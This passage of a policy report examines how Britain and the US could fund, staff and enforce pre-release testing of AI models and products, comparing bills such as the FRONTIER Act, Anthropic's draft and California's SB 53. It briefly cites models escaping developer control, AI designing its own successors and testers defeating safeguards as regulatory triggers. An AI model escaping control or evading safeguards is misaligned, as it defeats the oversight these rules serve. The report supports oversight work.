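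Every company in a group pays a levy, whether or not it has a product in testing that year. The FCA already raises its budget from the firms it regulates, and Ofcom charges fees to large online services. A levy gives a laboratory steady income and lets it investigate a suspicious model without first billing the developer. It suits frontier models because a few rich companies make most of them. If developers of such models earned £5 billion a year in Britain, a levy of 1.5 per cent of that revenue would raise £75 million. But it would raise nothing from a foreign developer that gave its model away.

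Paying for testing through general taxation is better for small companies with high-risk products, and for open-weight models that nobody sells in the UK. It keeps testers financially independent of the industry but leaves them vulnerable to spending cuts. Parliament could combine a levy for frontier models, fees for most products and public money to reduce the fees for small firms.

Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation, would spread skills without permanent hiring. An AISI researcher could spend six months at the MHRA teaching assessors how language models fail, while an MHRA assessor teaches AISI staff what makes a medical error dangerous. Secondees from developers would bring rarer knowledge, but they should not test their employer's models or those of its competitors.

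A shared pool of testers would help regulators that need them only occasionally. If ten regulators each needed eight tester-weeks of work a year, a shared team of two could do all 80, whereas ten specialists hired separately would have too little to do. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a common hub in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), so that regulators of every size could share expertise, research and training. Two years later ministers chose separate grants instead, although financial and medical regulators both need people who know how to attack a language model.

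### How many testers Britain would need

A rough estimate comes from this formula:

testers = systems per year × tester-weeks per system ÷ working weeks per tester

The calculation below assumes 44 working weeks a year, after holidays and training. It covers only outside testing, not the developer's own tests, managers and lawyers.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models per year | 15 | 40 |
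| Tester-weeks per model | 30 | 120 |
| **Testers for frontier models** | **about 10** | **about 110** |
| High-risk products per year | 200 | 2,000 |
| Tester-weeks per product | 3 | 12 |
| **Testers for products** | **about 14** | **about 545** |
| **All testers** | **about 24** | **about 655** |

The low figure for frontier models is based on AISI's record of testing more than 30 systems in roughly its first two years. The high figure assumes that developers release models faster and that the law also covers major updates. Thirty tester-weeks would allow six for each of five subjects: hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and loss of control. The exercise at OpenAI took six tester-weeks, although it tested a monitoring system instead of a model. The high case allows four times as many tester-weeks, for repeat tests and laboratory trials with beginners.

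The numbers of products are assumptions. A law that covered only software able to endanger life might apply to 200 new products a year, while one that also covered recruitment, lending and education might apply to 2,000. Three tester-weeks matches METR's exercise at Anthropic, and 12 matches the earlier example of four people working for three weeks.

AISI has £66 million a year and roughly 100 technical staff. That is about £660,000 for each technical employee, which also covers computing power, other staff and research. At that rate, frontier testers would cost about £7 million a year in the low case and £73 million in the high case. If each product tester cost £150,000 a year, product testing would add about £2 million in the low case and £82 million in the high case, bringing the total to between £9 million and £155 million a year.

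Even in the high case, testing frontier models would take about as many people as AISI's present technical staff, so AISI would have to hire more people or give up its other research. The total depends most on the number of products. No single British body is likely to recruit 545 product testers, so developers and approved bodies would have to do most of the product testing. Official testers could then repeat the tests on a sample. Checking one product in ten in the high case would take about 55 people.

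An annual average also understates the number needed at busy times. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September 2026. If three models arrived together and testers had four weeks, even the low case would require more than 20 frontier testers at once, twice the average. A laboratory could meet such peaks by keeping a list of outside specialists who had security clearance and had agreed to work at short notice.

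## Turning test results into a decision to release, delay or withdraw

Once the testers have reported, somebody has to decide what happens to the product. The main possibilities are:

- Release: the triage tool meets its pass marks and hospitals can buy it.
- Release with conditions: a nurse must check every patient whom the tool ranks as non-urgent, or a developer may sell a model that is good at hacking only to vetted security companies.
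- Delay: the developer fixes a specific fault and repeats the tests that the fix could affect.
- Refusal: nobody knows how to fix the fault, so the product stays off the market.
- Withdrawal: the product is already in use, and the company has to stop supplying it or switch it off.

Withdrawal harms customers most, because they may already depend on the product. A withdrawal order should let them go back to an earlier version that passed the tests, if there is one.

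British law gives someone the power to refuse a self-driving vehicle or a higher-risk medical device, but not a frontier model. This is one of the gaps the Commons business committee wanted to fill.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a model may go on sale only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests get past its safeguards. Testers make 1,000 independent requests and none succeeds. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so the developer can't show that the model meets the standard and a regulator can't show that it doesn't. If the burden of proof is on the developer, release is delayed until testers have made about 3,000 requests without a failure, whereas if it is on the regulator, the model can go on sale without further tests.

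Before release, it makes sense for the developer to have to show that the model is safe, because it has the model, the training records and the computers, and so can settle doubts most easily. If the regulator had to prove danger, the developer would have a reason to test less, since any extra test might give the regulator evidence.

No developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a law that demanded this would block every frontier model. The developer should have to prove narrower claims, for example that it ran the required tests properly and that the safeguards reached the pass mark. After release, the regulator should have to justify a suspension, because suspending a model also harms customers who bought the product lawfully. The regulator could be allowed to suspend a model for a few weeks on reasonable grounds, but need stronger evidence to extend the suspension.

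### When the deadline passes without a decision

A law also has to specify whether a developer can release a system if the regulator hasn't decided in time. Under British medical law, a company that has notified the MHRA of a trial of an unapproved device can go ahead if the agency doesn't object within 60 days, but a company that applies to sell a new medicine has to wait for a licence, however long that takes.

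Suppose a regulator has ten testers, and three frontier models arrive together, each needing 30 tester-weeks. After four weeks, the testers have done 40 of the 90 tester-weeks. If the regulator's silence at that point counts as approval, all three models go on sale with less than half the work done, and developers learn to launch when the regulator is busy. If silence counts as refusal, the models wait another five weeks. Under that rule, a regulator could also keep a model off the market indefinitely without giving a reason the developer could challenge.

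A reasonable compromise would let a developer release a model if the regulator had not responded within 30 days of testers getting full access. The regulator could extend this period once, by up to 30 days, if it gave written reasons. For an open-weight model, no response should count as refusal, because nobody can reverse a mistaken approval.

### Two bills in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. Anyone who released a system, including as open source, without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

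The bill sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated could release the system however bad the report was. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to wait for the report. The programme's main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, noted that the bill provided no new funding but predicted that the programme would grow into active regulation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee in September 2025.

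The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or another harmful act without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

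The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. The process would then have two stages:

1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary assessment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last 45 days at most.
2. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it, but only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

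If the department did nothing, the restriction would end, which would favour the developer. An order could also cover only some customers or uses, or apply only until the developer added a particular safeguard.

Anyone who defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. Its executives would be less willing to risk the other penalty, which is up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

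The FRONTIER Act is much weaker against a model that falls short of the required standard without threatening an imminent catastrophe. The verifier would recommend fixes, and the developer would have to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The bill penalises developers for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, but has no specific penalty for ignoring its recommendations. Later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the bill on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees.

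### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, even without an emergency. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they published no text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

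Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It uses the FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. However, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

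Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would start when they finished their assessment, which could be well after they noticed the danger. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

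*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

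### California's law and Newsom's plan

California's SB 53 is in force, but it does not let the state block a release. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, summarises the law's main duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks, publish reports on their models and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", because developers design their own precautions and officials check their claims.

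In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to draft rules that included a "kill switch", an idea he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*).

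Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could block part of the plan by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from creating new duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The ban would probably cover compulsory independent testing in California. Emergency shutdown powers might survive because they are not on the list.

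| Design | What triggers action | Who decides | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Release without taking part in federal testing | The Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody can refuse release because of a bad result | At least $1 million a day | Bill in a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Commerce Secretary | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | Bill in two House committees |
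| Senate draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | The same level of harm, from three specified causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Contempt of court for defying an order | Proposal to lawmakers; company revising part of it |
| SB 53 | Failure to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework | Attorney General enforces the duties; nobody can block a release | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
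| Newsom's recommendations | An emergency, for a shutdown | The state | For legislation to set | Not yet law |

### Who should set the acceptable level of risk

Anthropic's draft uses the same figures that California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had already used, which weakens the objection that a company should not decide how many deaths justify stopping its own product. Its choice of conditions is more open to criticism, because the draft requires the risk to be imminent. Before release, a model may be able to help someone make a virus when nobody is yet known to be planning to use it that way. The developer's lawyers could then argue that the risk was not imminent, and the government would have to convince a judge that it was.

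The 50-person threshold also specifies how much harm would count but not how likely it must be. For major industrial hazards, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, specifies both. Since 2001 it has suggested treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as an intolerable risk if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If 40 frontier models each just met that limit, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1 in 125 a year, so the limit for each model would have to be stricter. Nobody can yet measure such a small probability for a frontier model, but an assessor could ask whether the developer's safety case made it plausible that the risk was within the limit.

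Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This would allow useful models with small risks, but it could also allow models with quite large risks. If a model had expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion and the model would pass. The people who suffered the damage might have received none of the benefits. The developer would probably supply the forecast of benefits.

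SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them choose their own thresholds, so a developer with a lenient framework can legally release a model that a stricter framework would block. The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements, but a developer could still wait up to 30 days to publish its reason for an important change to its framework, and might release the model in that time.

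Developers have knowledge that lawmakers need, and a threshold set without it could become useless within a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that legislation cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of development. He is free to argue for these measures, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question. Parliament could set the tolerable harm and probability, and a regulator could turn them into pass marks with advice from AISI and developers.

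### Appeals

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would have to disclose the evidence, show that it was adequate and decide within 30 days. An official chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, so the department would be reviewing its own decision. No court could intervene before a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then overturn that order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the model would stay restricted during the case unless the court ruled otherwise.

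Anthropic's draft would require the case to go before a judge before the regulator could act. This would protect a developer from a minister who wanted to punish it for political reasons, but a dangerous model could remain on sale during the court case. A British law could instead let the regulator act first and give the developer a hearing before an independent tribunal within two weeks. Technical experts could sit with the judge, and the tribunal could hear the details of an attack in private.

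The law should also allow challenges to a decision to release. If only developers could appeal, a regulator would risk a court case only when it blocked a model, which could make it too lenient. Parliament could limit the right to challenge an approval before the tribunal to other regulators, so that competitors could not sue over every launch.

### When to test again

A decision to release a model is based on a particular version, used in a particular way. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report, including the results of any risk assessments, for a "substantial modification". Examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its parameters. Officials would have 180 days to set detailed criteria. A regime for both models and products would need at least these triggers:

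| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| More capability | Further training makes a model better at programming | Dangerous capabilities, and then the safeguards |
| New tools | An agent gains access to customers' email | Resistance to hidden instructions, and the harm the agent could do with its new access |
| Weaker safeguards | A developer loosens a filter that blocked nurses' reasonable questions | Resistance to misuse |
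| New use | A company adapts a general assistant to rank patients | Accuracy, fairness and performance with nurses |
| Incident | An agent attacks an outside company | The failure itself, in every product that uses the same model |

A test result can become outdated even if the product hasn't changed, for example when someone publishes a new way to defeat a model's safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that concluded its earlier favourable finding was no longer valid would have seven days to tell the government and the developer.

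Full tests after every small update would be wasteful. Developers could run a short automatic test on each version and repeat the full tests if the score moved by more than a set amount. They should measure the change from the last fully tested version, as with updates to medical devices.

### Why open-weight releases need a stricter decision

A developer cannot control copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. This makes it difficult to attach conditions to the release and impossible to withdraw the model, so the regulator has to get the original decision right.

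Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that testers have missed a dangerous fault. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, the public would be exposed until the developer found the fault and switched the model off, say after ten days. If people kept using an open-weight model for three years, the exposure would be about 110 times as long. To keep the expected harm the same, the chance of a missed fault would have to fall to about 1 in 5,500. This assumes that the harm per day stays constant, but it might fall as defenders fixed weaknesses or rise as people improved the model.

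An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover altered versions of a model as well as the original. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

One solution would be to release such models in stages. The developer would host the model for six months and publish the parameters only if no serious fault appeared and the model passed tests with its safeguards removed. This would delay useful work, for example by a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep patients' records private. A regulator could exempt models that were clearly no more dangerous than those already available for download.

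### A failed safeguard test two weeks before launch

Suppose the American developer of Heron, the imaginary model behind the triage tool, the lending assistant and the network agent, plans to launch a new version in 14 days. The model passes its capability tests because it can't help a beginner make a virus and its hacking ability is below the level at which it would be too dangerous to sell at all. But it is good enough at hacking to need strong safeguards. To pass, these must withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and a tester defeats them in three hours.

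Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary by day 3. The Secretary could give the developer until day 13 to repair the safeguards and, if the repair failed, issue a provisional order stopping the launch for up to 45 days.

The emergency power would not apply if the verifier expected criminals to use Heron to rob thousands of small businesses, with no single incident causing close to $1 billion of damage. If an earlier assessment had been favourable, the verifier could take until day 7 to report that it was no longer valid, and the developer could take until day 14 to reply. The verifier's opinion on the reply might not arrive until day 21, a week after the launch.

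Anthropic's draft would give the government less time. If the evaluator found the fault on day 0 but needed ten more days to finish its assessment, its report might not reach the Commerce Department until day 13. Officials would then have one day to persuade a judge that the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough. If the evaluator reported the fault immediately, officials would have almost two weeks, but they would still lose if they could show only thousands of small robberies.

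In Britain, AISI might not have the model. If it did, its testers could tell the developer about the fault the same day and help check a repair, without lawyers or formal notices. Most developers would probably want to fix such a serious fault. But if the repaired safeguards lasted only 15 hours, AISI could not require them to last 40. The developer could launch on day 14, and the three British companies that use Heron might never hear about the failed test.

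A British regulator with suitable powers could allow the launch on condition that only vetted security companies could use Heron's hacking abilities. The developer would have to show that this restriction worked and then submit the repaired safeguards for another 40-hour test. It would not need to repeat the capability tests if it had changed only the filters, but if it had retrained the model, it would have to repeat at least the tests whose results the retraining could have changed, even if that delayed the launch.
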